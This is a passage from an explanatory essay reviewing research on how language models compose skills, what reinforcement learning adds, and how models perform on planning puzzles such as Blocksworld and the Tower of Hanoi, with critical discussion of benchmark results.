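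Later theoretical work kept the power law but cast doubt on the strict order. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives power-law frequencies from a model of how training data cluster, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training. In that paper's alternative, the Domino model, the time to learn the *n*-th skill is proportional to *n* when training uses a common type of optimiser. Rare skills would still come late, but in the example above the 100th would take 100 times as long as the first instead of 1,000 times.

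### Skills that need other skills

The original model also treats skills as independent, which is surely wrong for many of them. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four of the odd-or-even problems, each on its own four bits, and a fifth that covered all 16 bits. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the fifth problem when the training data included the four simple ones, but none of the 40 did when trained on the fifth alone, even after two billion examples. A network that has already learned the simple problems only needs to combine their four answers to solve the fifth, instead of finding 16 positions at once.

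So a model can lack a skill because it lacks the simpler skills beneath it, even when examples that require the skill are common in the training data. The failure on four-digit multiplication was similar, since practice with written steps let the same small network learn what it otherwise couldn't. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived, and that developers do train good narrow systems on narrow data, such as those for self-driving cars, which don't need to read.

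They also found that the skills were not neatly separated inside the network, so a network can have a patchwork of skills without having a separate group of neurons for each one. They trained networks on two unrelated families of problems, then deleted neurons to try to remove the ability to solve one family while keeping the other. Some ability on the unwanted family often survived or came back after a little training, although this varied a lot between networks. Training the networks further with a penalty that pushed them to use fewer neurons made the wanted skill much easier to isolate.

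### From single functions to pairs

No model could learn every combination of skills separately. With *k* skills there are about *k*² ordered pairs, so 25 skills give 625 pairs, 15,625 triples and 390,625 sequences of four. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) makes this point and adds that a model must first recognise that a task is a combination and then match the right skill to each step. The order of the steps also matters. Removing the vowels from "banana" gives "bnn", and then merging identical adjacent letters gives "bn". If the merging comes first, it changes nothing, and removing the vowels then gives "bnn".

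In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions like these to test whether a model can learn to combine skills. They taught 25 operations on strings of letters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving each a meaningless name such as "func_16". The model saw the definitions only while producing the first worked examples. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct ones with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

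In a second stage, the models practised some of the functions, either alone or in pairs. The researchers trained some models with reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct final string, and further fine-tuned another on its own correct solutions. They then tested the models on combinations of functions that the models had learned singly but had not practised in this stage.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
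|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%. Before this training, more than half of the model's failures on combinations of three were selection failures, in which it ignored the combination, for example by applying one function and stopping. After training, these disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were execution errors within a single function.

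The model still combines functions unreliably. If its only problem were independent errors on each function, 64% accuracy on two functions would imply about 80% per function and 51% on three, well above the 27% it achieved. One reason may be that some functions, such as those that double every letter, produce a longer string for the next function to process.

Some of the ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 − 14 + 18 = 99). A model that had learned basic arithmetic for Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on string problems, including some that combined two functions, it solved 35%, without any practice at combining operations in Countdown. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. This is broader transfer than most human training studies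 have found, but both tasks are small and artificial, and accuracy on four-number problems reached only about 6%.

### When practice on the parts is not enough

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion with *OMEGA*, a benchmark that distinguishes three kinds of generalisation in mathematics, loosely following the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a larger problem, such as counting rectangles in a dodecagon after practice on octagons. Compositional generalisation combines methods learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires abandoning a familiar method for a different one, such as replacing a long list of cases with a count of every possible word minus the forbidden ones.

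The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems for each test. On logic puzzles, the model started at around 30% and gained 61 points on problems like those in training and 53 on the harder, exploratory ones. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8. On combined problems the model mostly gained a few points or nothing, even after it had become much better at both parts. On transformative problems its accuracy usually stayed close to zero. In one case, finding the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy on the unconventional problems from 70% to 40%, presumably because it made the model more likely to stick with the familiar method.

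Yuan and colleagues argue that OMEGA found little composition because its training problems never rewarded it. Their own model failed in the same way when trained on single functions, which supports this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes how practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models were trained on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. They did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. The scores were 69% against 40% for models with 4 billion weights, and 78% against 58% for models with 30 billion.

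But OMEGA's combinations are also harder than applying one skill after another. Two of the training skills are finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. Comparing their real roots wouldn't reveal it, because *x*² + 1 has none. A solver has to recognise that the idea of a common divisor also applies to polynomials, which is closer to what Gick and Holyoak asked of people than to applying func_2 after func_16.

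*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes the same distinction. After reinforcement learning, a model could merge separately learned parts of a physics simulation into one program, perhaps because combining them required no new idea. It still scored near zero on motions that needed a different kind of solution. The structure of a combination also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)). Perhaps writing from left to right forces the model to commit to *a* before it has worked out the rest.

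These are mostly small models, and leading models have since produced proofs of long-open problems, so the near-zero scores on transformative problems don't mark a limit for language models in general. The results do show that a model can improve at separate skills without improving at problems that combine them.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If models need practice on combinations, it matters whether reinforcement learning can create a procedure or only makes an existing one more common. The method rewards attempts that the model already makes, which is some reason to suspect that it only makes existing procedures more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

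An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average success on one attempt has risen from 1% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first.

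Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead, because when the researchers read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

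Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued the opposite a month later in *ProRL*. They ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In their results, training helped most where the base model had been weak. Sun and colleagues looked for that pattern in OMEGA and didn't find it consistently.

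Yuan and colleagues' results on strings may explain part of the disagreement. On problems with one or two functions, which the base model could often solve, its disadvantage relative to the trained model shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On problems with five functions, the gap widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. A benchmark of mostly easy problems would therefore hide whatever the trained model had learned on the hard ones.

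The dispute is also partly about the word "new". A base model gives every string of tokens some probability, so it can in principle write any solution. If a solution needs ten good decisions and the base model makes each with a probability of 10%, it will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. For any practical purpose the model has acquired a new ability, even if one can also describe the change as reweighting.

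In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. It could work forwards from the start, which suits problems that ask for a result, or backwards from the result, which suits problems that ask for the starting number. After fine-tuning, a model that knew both methods chose between them at random and got about 80% right, the same as models that knew only one. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then taught it to match the method to the problem, and it reached at least 95%. The models that knew only one method levelled off at 50 to 60% and never invented the other, so the training repaired a failure to select the right method but did not supply a missing one.

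In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did see new procedures emerge. They trained a transformer from scratch to simplify strings of symbols, using chains of single steps, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several valid steps into one and to reuse the merged steps on other problems. Fine-tuning on correct solutions instead produced many invalid shortcuts. The result was similar on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, which had ordinary pretraining. After training, it needed only 16 attempts to find compact solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

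So reinforcement learning can apparently build larger procedures out of smaller ones, but I know of no comparable evidence that it supplies the smallest ones. It also needs some early success to reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A supervised warm-up with examples of combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half the budget of the run that had no warm-up. With functions that never change a string's length, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning, which fits the suspicion that longer strings cause some of the errors. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning substantially improves generalisation after supervised examples of combinations.

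Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more sceptical. In their experiments on writing short programs, the model learned to combine operations from a handful of examples that it couldn't solve by a shortcut, but not from ten times as many examples with shortcuts. Reinforcement learning never extended the depth it could handle, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' gains on three and four functions. The tasks and the starting examples differ, and nobody seems to have run both methods on both tasks.

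### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

A model that can sort a list in Python might have learned how sorting works, or only how Python programmers write it. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 with two deliberately awkward programming languages, BF and Befunge. BF has only eight single-character commands, so printing a letter means adding ones to a memory cell until it reaches that letter's code. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any of four directions. The prompt explained each language in full and gave one to ten examples.

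The models averaged 12% in BF and 29% in Befunge. The BF tasks were to print a two-letter word, copy five characters and sort five items. Giving the models ten examples instead of one raised their BF average by only about 4 points. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better than the rest in BF, yet with ten examples it printed the word correctly 65.5% of the time and sorted the items 1% of the time. In Befunge, most models could print words after seeing ten examples, but none could write a program for factorials, and the best score on Fibonacci numbers was 2%.

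This is fair evidence that knowing an algorithm in one notation didn't enable these models to write it in another, but weaker evidence that they lacked the general idea of sorting. A good Python programmer who had just read the rules of BF would probably also fail to write a sorting program on the first attempt, because each comparison and swap takes many tiny operations. The scores are also two years old, and o1's lead suggests that they depend heavily on how developers train the model.

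The researchers blame the usual order of training. They suspect that predicting human text first leaves a model with habits that later reinforcement learning can't undo, partly because developers penalise it for straying too far from the original model. They tested the idea on a small Go board. A program that learned only by reinforcement learning won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated strong players and then trained under a mild penalty, and 92% against one with a stricter penalty. But they expect both kinds of training to work equally well in Go with no penalty and unlimited time, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the penalty than about the effect of imitation.

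### Long chains from short steps

Next-token prediction can produce step-by-step reasoning, but this seems to depend on how the training text is written. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, October 2026) considers text in which each token depends only on the few before it. Each short stretch of text is then like a junction, each possible next token is like a road to another junction, and a chain of reasoning is like a route from a question to an answer. A model that has learned every road can follow routes it has never seen.

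There are usually far fewer roads than routes. For example, if a network has ten rows of three junctions, with roads from every junction to all three in the next row, it has 81 roads but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random routes needed to cover a fraction 1 − ε of all routes is at most the number of roads divided by ε. Covering 95% of the routes in this example therefore takes at most 81/0.05 = 1,620 random routes on average. They also prove that in some such networks, short routes alone cover every road, so a model could learn long chains from short ones. In their experiments, transformers learned more than 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

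This is the most optimistic version of the patchwork view. However, the transformers relied on the steps being visible in the text. When the researchers relabelled the tokens in a way that depended on their position but left the underlying structure unchanged, the models didn't discover the rule behind the labels. They needed about as many examples as if every relabelled road were a separate one.

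Nadgir and colleagues also found that writing out extra text helped models only when it recorded the current state of the problem. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations, and it got 97.3% right when it wrote out the current equation after every operation. When it listed only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides", "divide by −4"), it got 58.7% right, hardly better than the 56.4% it got with no reasoning. On stories in which characters move objects without each other's knowledge, a model that recorded who believed what after each event scored 86.6%, while one that retold the events at similar length scored 43.8%.

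Ordinary reasoning models seem to work partly this way. Qwen3-14B kept three quarters of its normal accuracy on school mathematics with access to only the question and its last 70 tokens, although its correct solutions were normally about 1,000 tokens long. To do the same on graduate-level science, it needed the last 900 of about 6,000 tokens. When the recent tokens were replaced with the same number picked at random from its earlier reasoning, it kept none of its accuracy on school mathematics and 27% on science.

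Working from the latest written state makes a model more vulnerable to errors. When the researchers occasionally replaced the next operation with a random one, the models that wrote out every equation lost more accuracy than those that wrote none. They had learned to rely on the last equation, so a mistake in it carried into the later ones. Models that wrote down the state less often were more likely to recover, because they went back to the original problem, but they also reached more right answers through wrong steps.

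## Planning puzzles: Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

Planning also means linking short steps into a long chain, and in a puzzle a simple program can check every step. Much of the argument about whether language models can reason has therefore been about puzzles such as Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi.

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands next to them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: take C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. Achieving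 the two parts of the goal in the order given doesn't work, because once A is on B, the hand must take A off again before it can move B.

A disguised version keeps the structure of the problem but replaces the names. In the best-known one, by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University, taking C off A becomes "feast C from A". This action requires "C craves A" and two other conditions with similarly arbitrary names to be true. The same six actions, renamed, solve the puzzle.

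A program that searches through possible states doesn't use the names, so the disguise doesn't affect it. If a language model solves the standard version and fails the disguised one, the names must have been helping it. Perhaps words like "stack" and "table" trigger a routine it memorised from the many Blocksworld examples in its training data. That would be a selection failure, since the routine would still work on the disguised problem. However, familiar names also make a problem easier to read and remember, so a general reasoner with limited memory would show a gap too, as would most people.

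The early results fitted the memorisation account well. In 2023, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of small Blocksworld problems but at best a few per cent of the disguised ones. Kambhampati argued that language models retrieve plans that look roughly right, and that they could suggest ideas for a conventional program to check but could not plan by themselves. In 2024 the same group found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved nearly all the standard problems and about half the disguised ones.

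### 360 harder tasks

Those problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated and much harder tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, an elevator that must deliver passengers, and a team of planetary rovers. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The disguised version replaced the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings.

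They compared the models with three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes for each task. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

| System | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
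| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard tasks and no disguised ones, as the memorisation account predicts. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning.

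In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the disguised domains from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Transport, Floortile (robots that paint tiles) and Sokoban (a box-pushing game). It never identified the other four. Yet disguising the tasks lowered its score by 7 in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If recognition explained the model's score, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

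This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on familiar names, but it doesn't count against the patchwork view, because a specialised procedure can respond to structure instead of names. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini put every block on the table and then build the goal. This well-known method always works in Blocksworld, though sometimes with unnecessary moves, but it is no use for planning an elevator's route.

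The scores also vary a lot between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 standard tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 of the rover tasks, about half as many as each of the classical planners. It also failed 9 of the elevator tasks, although all three planners solved every one. A person could solve any of the elevator tasks by carrying the passengers one at a time, but the plans can be long, and LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps. Gemini's failures there probably have more to do with the length of the plans than with a lack of insight.

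The models can still sometimes produce long valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps for the elevator problem. But the models need far more computing resources than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Short plans and strange names

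Putting every block on the table first produces a valid plan, but not always a short one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. In most of its Blocksworld problems, each tower contains at most one goal block, so the minimum number of actions is easy to calculate. Clearing each block above a goal block takes two actions (take it off, put it down), and so does moving each goal block except the one at the bottom of the goal stack. In one small problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are above block 3 and three are above block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions. The model also has to work out which blocks form each tower, because the problem lists facts such as "b34 is on b3" in random order.

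Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, whereas beyond about 25 goal blocks LAMA either failed or gave plans that were increasingly longer than necessary. They also rewrote the puzzles as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it failed occasionally from around 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150.

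Some of Bohnet and colleagues' figures don't fit the sudden switch they describe, from perfect plans to complete failure. On the standard set with many goal blocks, the model solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. With two goal blocks in each tower, it still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 10%. They suggest that the model has learned an efficient strategy for goal blocks it can uncover independently, and uses a cruder one when the blocks get in each other's way.

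LAMA is the closest to a general algorithm in this comparison, because it runs the same kind of search in every domain. The language model Gemini beat it with what looks like a specialised method: find the right tower, clear the block, move it, and go on to the next. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, regardless of the type of problem, which suggests that it worked through the moves one by one. Most failed attempts were among the longest, so it may simply have run out of tokens.

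A weaker model depends much more on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time. It solved 27 with the original names, then 25, 19 and 15, and 16 with every name replaced. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same, so renaming made the problems no harder for a search program.

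The researchers also showed that that kind of difficulty can be measured well. A decades-old estimate, calculated as if no action ever undid the effects of another, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, averaged over three domains. But plan length was a poor predictor of Qwen's performance, since Qwen solved almost none of the parcel delivery problems, however short the plan.

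Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop in Blocksworld to how easily the model can interpret the names. That seems right, but it covers two problems, because some of the extra failures were actions that broke a precondition and others were malformed actions. Breaking preconditions suggests that the model failed to track what the renamed actions do, while a malformed action may be only an error in copying a strange word. The study tested one model on 40 problems, which isn't enough to determine how much each problem contributed.

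### The Tower of Hanoi and the collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

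This makes the puzzle a severe test of reliability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish eight disks about 77% of the time, ten disks about 36% and twelve under 2%. Its success rate would drop steeply as disks were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported such a cliff in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, these were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat under rules about who may be together. The models had to write out every move.

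On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains got shorter, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

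They also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and usually made an illegal move by about the fifth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seldom seen larger versions of River Crossing because these are rare on the web. Such uneven performance is what we would expect if the patchwork view were right.

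The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the results to confirm an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. Marcus conceded that many people also go wrong with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers for this reason, and that a machine worth calling generally intelligent should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable thing to want from a product, but it is a different question from whether a system has general intelligence. A person who gets lost at move 150 hasn't shown that they lack it. Kambhampati, whom Marcus quotes, was more measured, saying that language models don't reliably learn "any single underlying algorithm", but that this need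 not make them useless.

### What the models got wrong

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of Lawsen's objections, that the Apple team marked models as failing on impossible puzzles, is correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

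Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the models collapsed well before that. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models chose to stop early. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also tested several models with 15 disks, asking for a short program that solves the puzzle rather than a list of moves. They nearly always succeeded, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

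The Apple team replied in an appendix to the paper. They dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and noted that the models already failed with three pairs. They also pointed out that models went wrong long before they could have run out of space. With eight disks, the first bad move typically came around move 40 of 255. Removing the randomness in how the model picks each token didn't help either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with the usual randomness, but failed at them without it. *The Illusion of Thinking* also argues that programs for solving these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

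The replies make more sense if we separate choosing a method from carrying it out. The programs show that the models had the right algorithm, even if they had memorised it. That would also explain why adding the algorithm to the prompt didn't help. So the wrong moves were largely execution errors. Writing out hundreds of moves one by one when a ten-line program would do is a poor choice of method, as it was for Sotala's sliding puzzle, but here the instructions required it.

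However, a constant rate of execution errors doesn't explain the whole pattern. If the first error typically comes at around move 40, roughly one move in 40 goes wrong. A model with that error rate would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves ((39/40)³¹ ≈ 0.46), but Claude solved nearly all of them. The models must therefore have made more errors per move on larger puzzles. Claude also made its first mistake within 50 moves on 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves on 10 disks, which is especially hard to reconcile with a constant rate.

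A likely reason, which Lawsen mentions, is that on large puzzles models tended to skip working through the positions in their chain of thought and go straight to the final list of moves. That would make errors more common and explain why the chains of thought got shorter. If so, the collapse began with a selection failure, in which the model switched from a careful method to a careless one, and the execution errors followed from it.

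### A million moves without a mistake

One way to test this explanation is to tell the model which method to use. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into 1,048,575 separate tasks. For each one, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move in a fresh call, and it had to return the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed the position on to the next call. The model never saw the rest of the solution, so earlier text couldn't distract it.

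The system also took votes. For each move it kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its mistakes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution would be free of errors about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The margin *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

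The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often several models got a single move wrong, and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. So a position with many disks isn't harder in itself. This supports the idea that the errors in Apple's experiment came from how the models worked through one long answer. It says nothing about whether a model can find the strategy, because the prompt supplied it. Someone also had to know in advance how to divide the task into steps. (Mohsenvand's worksheet for long multiplication relies on the same division of labour.)

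Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose that in some position a model makes the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%. If a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the right move wins about 23% of the time. If it needs a ten-vote lead, the right move wins less than 2% of the time, so extra votes make the error more likely.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used one model call per move for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it was close to zero for most moves but above 50% on a few with 12 or more pieces on each side. Voting couldn't repair those moves, and since each call showed the model only the current position, later calls couldn't correct the mistake.

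They address this by having the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagree, starting from both the current position and the one before it. They then count the votes for the current move across these longer attempts. A wrong move sometimes soon leads to an obvious contradiction, which the model can detect and fix. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves.

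A mistake that a model repeats in the same position looks more like a fault in its procedure than a slip. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models mostly struggled with different moves, so the moves don't seem to be intrinsically hard. The patchwork view can explain this easily, since each model would have learned its own rules, with gaps in different places. Anyone who thinks models use a general algorithm would have to explain why it fails on particular arrangements of identical pieces.

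Training can also supply a more reliable procedure. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes models trained to plan with a restricted, structured working memory. After training on a fairly small number of problems of each size, they solved more than 99% of new problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes. On the Tower of Hanoi, they solved an average of 92% of problems with 1 to 15 disks. Most of the failures came from arithmetic with numbers that were not in the training data, and these failures disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately. The planning procedure was sound but relied on unreliable arithmetic. This resembles Llama's failure to turn a correct sum back into a month.

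### A horizon of 19 to 31 steps

Some researchers think that unaided models will nevertheless hit a limit that training can't raise. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles that involve rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbours, and on seven other kinds of task that require tracking a changing state exactly. The horizon, which they define as the number of steps at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%, lay between 19 and 31 steps for the main set of models. When puzzles needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42% of them by reasoning in text, and 76 to 94% when they could call a search program.

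Guo and colleagues explain the horizon with an error rate that rises along the chain of thought. The chance of a mistake at step *d* is ε₀ + *cd*, where ε₀ is the error rate at the start and *c* is how much it grows with each step. The chance of getting through *m* steps without a mistake is then at most

exp(−ε₀*m* − *cm*(*m* + 1)/2)

The values used for GPT-4o are ε₀ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.001. At 22 steps, the two terms in the exponent are 0.44 and 0.253, so the probability of success is exp(−0.693), or 0.5. With a constant error rate of 2%, the probability would have fallen to a half at about 35 steps.

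There is little evidence for the explanation that the error rate rises because attention spreads more thinly as the text gets longer, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve the current state. Guo and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much information one layer of attention can retrieve, under an assumption about how different the stored items are. But for a model of about GPT-4o's size that limit is roughly 18,000 bits, and keeping track of 16 items in a row takes about 44. They accept that the limit doesn't affect their tasks and that they haven't deduced the error formula from it. The spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires, and they assume that a different change in attention, which they didn't measure, accounts for the rest.

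The numbers in the formula also come from the accuracy curve it is supposed to explain, so its good fit to that curve is weak evidence about the cause. Accuracy would also fall faster than a constant error rate predicts if models became less careful on longer problems, as they seem to have done in Apple's experiment. In about a fifth of the failures that Guo and colleagues examined, the model stopped too early.

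Other studies report plans far longer than 31 steps. With GPT-4o's values, the formula puts the chance of a valid 200-step plan at about one in 30 billion, yet several newer models have written valid plans longer than 200 steps in a single attempt. Those tasks may be more forgiving, since an elevator's position is easier to keep track of than the order of 16 items. The horizon must depend heavily on the model and the task. Guo and colleagues say that their figures for reasoning models are lower bounds, because they ran those models at medium effort. The newest model they tested is Claude Opus 4.5.

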